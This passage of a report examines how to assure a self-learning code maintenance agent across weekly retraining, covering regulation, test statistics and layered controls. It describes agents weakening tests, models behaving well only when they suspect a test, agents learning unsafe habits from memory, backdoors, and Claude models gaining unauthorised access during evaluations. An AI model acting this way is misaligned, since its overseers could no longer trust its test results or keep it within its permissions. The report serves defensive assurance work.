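Few makers have chosen this route. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified.

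Timing is probably part of the explanation, since the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and the agency had cleared 22 of those devices in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, and improving the algorithm. Only the retraining resembles what the maintenance agent does each weekend.

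Most devices also don't learn in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. A maker that doesn't intend to retrain its model has little reason to write a plan.

Outsiders can't check much of what the plans contain. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a public protocol and 72% a public impact assessment. The radiology review found no public summary that specified how much drift would lead the maker to retrain, and little about monitoring. These gaps matter because, as *AEGIS* points out, makers don't have to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA's adverse event database. The missing details may be in the confidential submissions.

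These figures show how many plans exist and what they are for, but not how often makers have used the plans to update a device or whether the updated devices were safer or more accurate.

### The EU AI Act: changes fixed in advance, and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

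A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that a new operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance. It exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them during the first assessment. The binding rule, Article 43(4), also requires the changes to appear in the technical documentation, according to the copy of its text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

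The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description fits notes in the maintenance agent's memory better than a training job that staff review and release. But weekly training could still not need a new assessment, because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned and assessed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a planned change, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow. A provider might write "the agent will improve by training on accepted patches", which would exclude almost nothing, or it might list data sources, settings and test limits. Since many providers assess themselves, they will be tempted to use the vaguer wording.

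The Act goes further than the other two schemes on feedback loops. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that the system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. The maintenance agent has such a loop because it trains on its own patches, including any faults that maintainers missed. The company could weaken the loop by limiting the share of agent-written patches in the training set and by always testing the agent on bugs that people fixed. Whether a habit of weakening tests counts as a "biased" output is debatable, but the same precautions would help.

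An agent that maintains billing software would probably not be high-risk, so the company could follow these rules voluntarily. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The postponement is part of a regulation of 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the regulation's changes line by line.

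### The three schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the approval covers | What triggers a fresh review | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version in one configuration | A major change | Probably a new evaluation every week, unless the model is outside the certified product |
| FDA plan | One version and a list of future changes | A change that is not listed, departs from the agreed method or misses its targets | Weekly training could continue; a new tool or underlying model would need review |
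| EU AI Act | A system for a stated purpose, with changes fixed in advance | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Much the same as under an FDA plan, with less certainty about how detailed the list must be |

The FDA's scheme suits the maintenance agent best because it makes the company commit to methods and limits before it sees the results. But the scheme still depends on predicting what will change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to bring similar provisions into EU device law, objects that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. The company can specify in advance the procedure and tests for retraining the agent every weekend, but it can't specify the resulting behaviour because it doesn't know what the agent will learn.

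### Freeze the agent, approve each version or approve a range

The company's three basic choices are to freeze the agent, to review every version in full, or to approve a range of changes and check only that each version falls within it.

The cost depends heavily on how often the agent changes. Suppose a full review takes 40 hours of staff time. Approving a range takes 120 hours a year, since somebody has to write the plan, set the limits and renew them. Checking a version against the range takes 2 hours, and one version in 20 falls outside it and needs a full review as well. With 240 working days in 48 weeks, the yearly totals would be:

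| Updates | Frozen | Full review of each version | Approved range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every working day (240) | 0 hours | 9,600 hours | 1,080 hours |
| Weekly (48) | 0 hours | 1,920 hours | 312 hours |
| Yearly (1) | 0 hours | 40 hours | 124 hours |

At 40 hours a week, reviewing weekly versions in full would occupy one person full time, and reviewing daily versions would occupy five. For a yearly update, a full review takes less time than writing a plan. On these figures, the range takes less time than full reviews from the fourth update in a year.

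Freezing the model avoids reviews, which helps explain its popularity. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to sell devices with a static model. But a frozen maintenance agent would gradually become outdated as the billing software changed, and it would keep any bad habits it had when the company froze it. The company would still have to scan its libraries for new vulnerabilities. It would also have to freeze the agent's memory, or the agent would keep learning without review.

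The range saves time because people look less closely at each version, which lets problems build up. Suppose the company lets each version fix up to half a percentage point fewer bugs than the one before. The agent starts at 75% and could fall to 51% after 48 weeks. Comparing every version with the one from 9 March prevents this. That version's limit was 145 bugs out of 200, or 72.5%, so the sixth week of decline would fail. FDA also recommends comparing modified versions with the device as it was before any of the planned changes. The subgroup tests for Fibresolve used the previous version for comparison, which makes no difference for a first update but would matter by the tenth.

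The company could also retrain the agent repeatedly until a bad version passes its tests by luck. If each bad version has a 10% chance of meeting the limits by luck and the team trains five, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. In the example, the company retrained once and had a reason to. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require the team to record failures and reserve some test cases for the final candidate.

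For the maintenance agent, a mixture would probably work best. The company would fix the permissions, the scoring tests and the monitor's policy, so that changing any of them needs the official's signature. Weekly training would go ahead within an approved range, and a new tool or underlying model would get a full review. A full review of the current version every three months would add 160 hours, bringing the total to 472 hours a year. That is about a quarter of the time needed to review every version in full, and a slow change that the weekly tests don't measure would develop for at most three months before somebody looked for it.

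## Why tests of one version may not hold for the next

The maintenance agent's weekly test uses 200 past bug reports, which is enough to detect that a new version weakens seven tests where the old one weakened two. Password leaks are rarer, and an agent prone to them may still not leak one in 200 reports. The company therefore needs to know how much a test with no leaks proves, and how much of that still holds after the next weekend's training.

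### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent leaks a password in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

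p ≈ 3/n

Drug makers use this "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medicine to 1975.

After 200 reports without a leak, the leak rate could be as high as 1.5%, so an agent that handles 300 reports a week could leak four or five passwords a week. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A company whose agents took a million actions a day, each as risky as one test run, could have 1,000 failures a day without contradicting the test. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

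Even these figures hold only under certain conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testers must draw the tests at random from the situations the system will actually meet, and that the method for deciding pass or fail must be correct. The runs must also be independent. If the company reaches 3,000 by giving the agent the same 200 reports 15 times, and the agent does the same thing each time, the company has only done 200 tests and the bound is still 1.5%. Runs that share a memory aren't independent either, because one bad note can affect every later run that retrieves it.

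*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming tests are independent can make reliability assessments very optimistic as clean tests accumulate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found cases where a clean record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. One possible explanation is that a very long run of identical results starts to suggest that the tests are all checking the same thing.

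The derivation also assumes that p is fixed. Training changes p, and the derivation does not limit by how much. Unless something else connects the two versions, tests of the old one do not count toward n for the new one, and n starts again at zero.

Some of the company's work carries over. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs when the model changes materially. So the company can keep its 200 reports, scoring server and limits, but it can't simply add last week's clean runs to this week's.

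### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Statisticians who study safety-critical software use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to relate evidence about one version to the next. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits them. The result is a lower limit on how confident the assessor should be.

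Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Before any testing, it is 90% sure that the agent meets a much stricter goal of one failure in 100,000. The worst case puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate right at the limit, where clean runs are least able to expose it:

confidence = 0.9 × A / (0.9 × A + 0.1 × B)

Here A is the chance of a clean record if the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and B is the chance if it fails once in 1,000. After 750 clean runs, A is 0.993 and B is 0.472, which makes the confidence about 95%. The rule of three requires 3,000 runs, although it uses "confidence" in a different sense. Fewer runs are needed here only because of the belief the company started with.

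*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a self-driving car that gets a software update. In the paper, the first version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim with 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. How much extra testing the updated car needed depended on how sure the assessor was that the update had made it no worse. The last column applies the paper's formula to the maintenance agent, after 750 clean runs of the old version.

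| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new car needs | Clean runs the new agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 210 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1,900 |

With 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. This is because the old version began with 90% confidence that it met its own goal, while initial confidence in the new version rests only on its link to the old one. The method treats the 20% chance that the new version is worse as a chance that it is bad enough to miss the target. A longer record on the old version doesn't always help. The best explanation of a very long record without failures is that the old version almost never fails, and the method then gives more weight to the possibility that only the old version was that good.

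Small doubts also add up when updates are frequent. Suppose the company is 99% sure each week that training has made the agent no worse, and the doubts are independent. Its confidence that the fifth new version is no worse than the original is then about 95%, and after 48 weeks it is 62%. If the company relied only on the original's record, it would need about 780 clean runs in that record to accept the fifth version, slightly more than it needed to accept the original. After 48 weeks, it would need about 2,800.

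In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as the winter record grew. They were 90% confident that summer was no worse, because difficult conditions made up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. The car itself stayed the same, and they left software changes to future work.

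The maintenance agent has no equivalent of the weather statistics. The company's main evidence that training made the agent no worse is the weekly test, which is too small to measure rare faults, and those faults are the reason for wanting the old record. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has a good way to supply one number it needs, which seems to me the weakest point of the method for learning agents.

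Aviation engineers face a milder form of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "bootstrapping", in which a year of safe flying by a few aircraft supports a claim about the safety of a larger fleet the next year. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, and they list software updates among the things that could make that assumption false.

Evidence of failure should carry forward too. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. When the company removed a dozen bad patches and retrained, it should have kept the old version's failures and successes in the new version's record.

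### Narrow training with broad effects

Whether 99% is a reasonable figure for "no worse" depends on how much training can change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it can change a great deal. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how they fine-tuned models to write insecure code when the prompts didn't request insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

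Later results vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points in deception and 13.4 points on a general test of misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one attempt that found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest, and another where the rate stayed well under 1%.

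*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, with a cause that is still contested. It is safest to treat the effect as real, sometimes large, and hard to predict for a given model and dataset. Choosing a well-behaved model may not help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with stronger initial alignment worsened more, though they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

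For the maintenance agent, the closest equivalent to the insecure code is a patch that quietly weakens a test. A dozen such patches in 300 make up 4% of a week's training data, whereas the experiments used datasets built around the bad behaviour, so any effect would probably be much smaller. A small effect is also easy to miss. If the agent gave a harmful answer to 0.5% of questions, a test of 200 questions would produce no harmful answers 37% of the time.

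*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy. A set of billing bugs doesn't test for either tendency, so the weekly test should also include some tasks unrelated to what the agent trained on.

### Agents that became less safe with experience

Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learned from ordinary work. They call it "misevolution" when this learning makes an agent worse.

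One was a coding agent much like the maintenance agent. It worked through three rounds of real software problems and saved the strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% before the three rounds to 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%.

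Other kinds of learning had similar results:

- Weights. Models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves became steadily less safe, even though the problems contained nothing harmful.
- Tools. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When offered outside code with something malicious hidden in it, the best of six models refused 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that to 69%.
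- Workflow. A system that reorganised its own steps to score better on coding went from refusing 36.3% of harmful requests to refusing 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless, since all it did was generate three answers and combine them.

A periodic safety test can be accurate and still go out of date before the next one. A simulated customer service agent stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The clean result at round 50 was accurate, but by the test at round 60 the agent's safety had collapsed. This was one scenario with ten test questions, so it is weak evidence of how common such collapses are.

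Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the effect came from the content of the memories or just from the longer prompts. All the memories came from harmless tasks. The table shows how often five of the models they tested carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Equally long prompt, no memories |
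|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the memories themselves were responsible. The proposed explanation is that agents learn from records of completed tasks how to proceed but not when to stop. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

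Skills that an agent saves can cause harm in later sessions. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four agents sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them written by an attacker, and erased everything between tasks except the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm reappeared in a new session of only harmless tasks. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious ones in 17, so a company that measured only performance on harmless tasks would often have approved a more dangerous version. In tests on one of the agents, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

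Experience can also make an agent safer. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), an agent doing household tasks kept a memory designed to record hazards and how to deal with them, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose steadily as it learned. The models in all these experiments are also weaker than the best current ones. Still, the experiments suggest that 99% confidence in "no worse" is too high for an agent that nobody has retested.

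*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that will go live, including its memory, tools and workflows. A company that tests new weights with an empty memory is testing a different agent from the one it will deploy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging adapters may invalidate the safety assumptions behind each adapter's tests, so a company with an adapter for each customer would have to test the combinations too.

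### When the model suspects a test

All of this depends on an agent behaving in tests as it does at work. But language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will produce the same clean record as one that always behaves well. Suppose the agent mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 96% of the company's 3,000 clean runs. That would leave only 120 runs in which it mentioned no test. On those runs alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/120, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 1,000. Even that bound assumes that the model writes down every suspicion in its reasoning.

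More realistic tests help. The company could give a new version the same live bug reports as the current one and hold back the new version's patches. This would leave fewer clues that it is a test than a set of old reports would. The company should also record how often each version's output says it may be under test. If a new version weakens fewer of the code's tests but says this twice as often, the improvement may not last once it goes live.

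### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some faults would escape even a perfectly realistic test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient method will detect.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The dishonest trainer adds a check that treats one part of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Testers who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find a single case where it misbehaves. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that ordinary software updates also rely on.

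Testers who can read the weights might notice that check. The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from, so the finished model looks honestly trained even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems used in cryptography, cannot be solved efficiently. It covers a simple type of model and does not apply to large language models.

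In both cases the attacker trains the model, which the supplier of the underlying model could do but a stranger who files bug reports couldn't. Most real backdoors are much cruder, and testers find some of them. But given the theorem, the company can't conclude from thorough testing that this version, or any other, has no backdoor. It has to rely on knowing who trained the model, and on limits that apply whatever triggers the behaviour.

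### What nobody can decide, and what engineers can still prove

A proof would cover the cases that tests miss, but no automatic method can supply one for every program. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete the company's backups. Someone could then write a program that runs another program where it can't reach the backups, and deletes them when that program finishes. The new program deletes the backups only if the original one finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

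This affects the maintenance agent because it writes and runs its own scripts. But the theorem only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still work within this limit if it may return "don't know" or if engineers restrict the programs it checks. If the company limits saved scripts to a short list of file operations and loops with a fixed number of repetitions, a checker can determine whether each script touches the backups.

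A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output is a finite system, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of just 100 tokens, too many to check. Any proof about one set of weights would also lapse when the weights change at the weekend, whereas a proof about the reference monitor holds until someone changes the monitor.

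### Assurance cases and AMLAS-RL

Neither tests nor proofs are sufficient alone, so engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The argument divides its main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence that somebody can inspect.

A safety case normally describes a system that does not change. For systems that learn by trial and error from a reward, Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed arguing that the system is in a safe configuration, can move safely to another, or can fall back to a safe state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work.

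In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical procedure, AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for models that learn from labelled examples. Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

1. Scoping. The team decides what safety requires. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
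2. Requirements for the learning component. The team translates these into terms the developers can use. Here nothing changes, because the learned controller does all the driving.
3. Data management. A trial-and-error learner generates its own data, so the team writes a training plan and a test plan instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.
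4. Learning. The developers design the reward, which pays the vehicle for getting closer to the goal and penalises unsafe zones and collisions. They train the controller and test it on 1,000 random missions.
5. Verification. The separate team runs its own tests, including some that start close to the obstacle. It also builds a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and calculates the probabilities from that.
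6. Deployment. The team tests the controller within the whole system and logs sequences of bad behaviour, partly to look for reward hacking.

The vehicle passed the developers' tests. These are the verification team's results:

| | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
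| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle failed two of the three requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The separate team and its hidden plan were clearly worthwhile. The passing results are less convincing, because with 500 missions a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%, and an average of 15.5 time steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20. A vehicle this close to its limits could fail after very little retraining.

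AMLAS-RL sends developers back to an earlier stage when a requirement fails, but it has no rule for which claims survive when a working system retrains. For the maintenance agent, they might divide like this:

| Stage | Claim | After a weekend's training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The requirements cover the harms that matter | Stands, unless the agent's job or permissions change |
| Requirements | Weakening at most 4 tests in 200 reports is strict enough | Stands |
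| Data management | The training patches are suitable | Lapses, because the patches are new |
| Data management | The test plan is adequate | Stands, if the agent hasn't seen the test cases |
| Learning | This reward and these settings produced acceptable behaviour | Lapses |
| Verification | This version meets the limits | Lapses |
| Deployment | The agent works safely with its memory and tools | Lapses, and can lapse midweek when the memory changes |
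| Deployment | The monitor enforces the permissions | Stands, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned |

Claims about an agent's behaviour lapse when a new version replaces the one tested, and they are most of what a customer would want to know. The other claims hold only provisionally. If the new version does something harmful that nobody had thought of, the claim that the assessment's scope covered the relevant harms was wrong from the start.

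*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for systems that keep changing. The pattern compares each version with the one before and requires evidence to have a date and an automatic link to earlier versions. If the company attached the hash of the weights and the memory snapshot to every test result, software could list the lapsed claims each Monday.

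### Updating the case from live data

Some engineers would go further and update the case continuously while the system runs. Bragg and Habli draw on earlier work on "dynamic safety cases", which recalculate confidence from operating data. This has advantages because live work is by definition representative, gives the model fewer signs of a test, and is plentiful. One maintenance agent takes 2,500 actions in a five-day week. If none is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is about 1 in 830. If 200 agents ran the same version for that week with no harmful actions, the bound would be about 1 in 170,000.

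The weekend's training then restarts the count. Each weekly version is replaced just when the evidence about it is strongest, and a company with a single agent never gets far below 1 in 1,000.

The count also includes only the failures that somebody notices. If monitoring catches a fraction d of them, a record with no detected failures gives:

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

At 60%, the bound for the 200 agents rises to 1 in 100,000. If the monitor can't detect a kind of failure, d is zero and the live data gives no bound. Training can also lower d, because harmful patches that the monitor misses stay in the training set.

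Evidence from live use also arrives too late for the people a failure harms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach by Bishop and colleagues that limits this harm by deploying a self-driving car in stages, increasing exposure only as safe operation accumulates. This approach suits a system that stays the same for months. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* states that monitoring is no substitute for evidence from before deployment. The customer service agent illustrates this, because 50 rounds of reassuring data gave no warning of what it learned next.

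Continuous updating works best for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse. For example, the company could make daily updates to its claim about the share of bugs the agent fixes properly. Continuous updating is a poor basis for a claim about leaked passwords, because the first evidence against that claim is a leak. The company could get more from its live data by training the agent less often. With monthly training, each version would take about 10,000 actions before its replacement, enough for a bound of 1 in 3,300, but the agent would take up to a month to learn from its mistakes.

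## How much risk the controls can be expected to remove

Even with monthly training, the maintenance agent's live record could rule out only rates above one harmful action in 3,300. At 120,000 actions a year, that rate would mean about 36 attempts a year, so a company with three such agents might plan for 100. The company's losses depend on how many attempts get past its controls and how much each of those costs.

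### Multiplying the layers

A simple estimate combines the three quantities:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that pass every layer × average loss from each

The average loss should include delayed costs as well as immediate damage. Breier and colleagues count lost customers and lawsuits among the delayed costs.

Suppose each harmful attempt has to get past three layers. The reference monitor wrongly allows 20% of attempts, the second reviewer overlooks 10%, and activity monitoring fails to stop 30% in time. These miss rates are illustrative, as are the 100 attempts and an average loss of 50,000 dollars. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through is:

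0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The expected loss is then 30,000 dollars a year, compared with 5 million with no controls.

Independence here means that an attempt that gets past the monitor is no more likely than any other to get past the reviewer. That often isn't true. Suppose a common cause, a single fault that defeats all three layers at once, is present for 5% of attempts. The share becomes:

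0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6%

The expected loss rises to 278,500 dollars, more than nine times the first estimate. The controls still prevent 94% of the losses, but the common cause now accounts for about 90% of what remains. This affects which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Halve the miss rate of every layer | 5.1% |
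| Add a fourth layer that misses 10%, but that the common cause also defeats | 5.1% |
| Halve how often the common cause occurs | 3.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% and that the common cause does not affect | 0.6% |

To reveal the problem and find the true combined miss rate, the company has to stage attempts against all the layers together. Testing the layers one at a time would give miss rates of 24%, 14.5% and 33.5%, which already include the effect of the common cause. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, which predicts that three or four of 300 staged attempts would get through, but about 17 would.

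### Where common causes come from

Shared credentials can make several controls fail at once. If one administrator account can change the monitor's policy, approve patches and switch off alerts, anyone who steals its password can defeat all three layers.

A shared model is harder to avoid. The company might use the same language model to write patches, review them and screen the logs, and a disguise that works on one copy will probably work on the others. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares this to common-mode failure in reliability engineering, where redundant copies share the same defect. Using models from different suppliers helps, although they may have learned from much of the same public text.

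Configuration errors can also affect many runs at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's public releases, as is standard in such tests, so one layer of control was already off when the isolation failed.

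Safeguards may be missing inside AI companies more generally, and a safeguard that has not been deployed has a miss rate of 100%. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Even when the layers have no common cause of failure, some attempts are harder for all of them to stop. Suppose half the attempts are crude, with miss rates of 5%, 2% and 10%, and half are well disguised, with miss rates of 35%, 18% and 50%. The average miss rates are still 20%, 10% and 30%, but about 1.6% of attempts get through, nearly all of them disguised, instead of the 0.6% found by multiplying the averages. This can get worse over time for a learning agent, because it trains on the patches that pass. If training eventually made every attempt a disguised one, 3.2% would get through,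 even though no layer had become worse at catching either kind.

### When every layer works as intended

Harm can also occur without any layer failing, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes. Traditional hazard analysis methods look for broken components and suit systems that do not learn. The paper adapts STPA, a method that starts from the losses people want to prevent, models who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

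Such a case might begin when the maintenance agent removes a check from an invoice test. The monitor allows the edit because its policy leaves test edits to the second reviewer. The reviewer approves it because all the remaining tests pass. Activity monitoring raises no alert because the number of edits is ordinary. Customers then receive wrong invoices even though each layer has followed its specification.

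Multiplying miss rates leaves out cases like this unless someone counts them as misses. Staged attempts against the whole system can include them if the testers judge the result by whether customers get correct invoices. Barrett and colleagues studied only simple control structures and left systems that modify their own training for later work, so their method would need extending to cover the maintenance agent's weekend training.

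### What insurance claims show about ordinary systems

Insurers' records give some idea of which controls work for conventional software. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' cyber claims with their answers to security questionnaires. Companies that hardened their systems, by applying secure settings and removing unneeded functions, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not. The factor was about three for tight management of privileged accounts, and a little over two each for software that detects attacks on individual machines, logging and monitoring, and prompt patching.

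Multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password to log in, had a factor of only 1.4, or about 29% fewer incidents. Yet Microsoft researchers who studied business accounts the same year estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99%. Both figures could be right, because Microsoft's researchers counted accounts, while Marsh McLennan counted companies, which have many ways in. An attacker who can't get into one account can try another, or exploit an unpatched server that doesn't require a login. A figure for how well a control blocks one route is therefore a poor estimate of how much it reduces an organisation's risk, and this applies to controls for AI agents too.

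The insurance figures are also correlations, and companies with a useless control can still have a much lower incident rate than companies without it. Suppose 500 well-run companies each have a 4% chance of an incident per year, and 500 badly run companies each have a 12% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies buy a new control that has no effect, but only 20% of the badly run ones do.

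| | Companies | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 400 well run, 100 badly run | 28 | 5.6% |
| Without it | 100 well run, 400 badly run | 52 | 10.4% |

An analyst who didn't know which companies were well run would conclude that the control nearly halves the risk. Hardening probably does help, since it removes things to attack, but a company that hardens all its servers is likely to be careful in other ways too.

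Other errors make controls look less effective than they are. Large companies attract more attacks and also buy more controls, and some buy them only after an incident. Companies with good logging detect break-ins that others would never notice. Companies hoping for cheaper insurance have a reason to overstate their controls on questionnaires, and a "yes" may describe a control that covers only half of a company's machines.

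### Whether such data exist for AI agents

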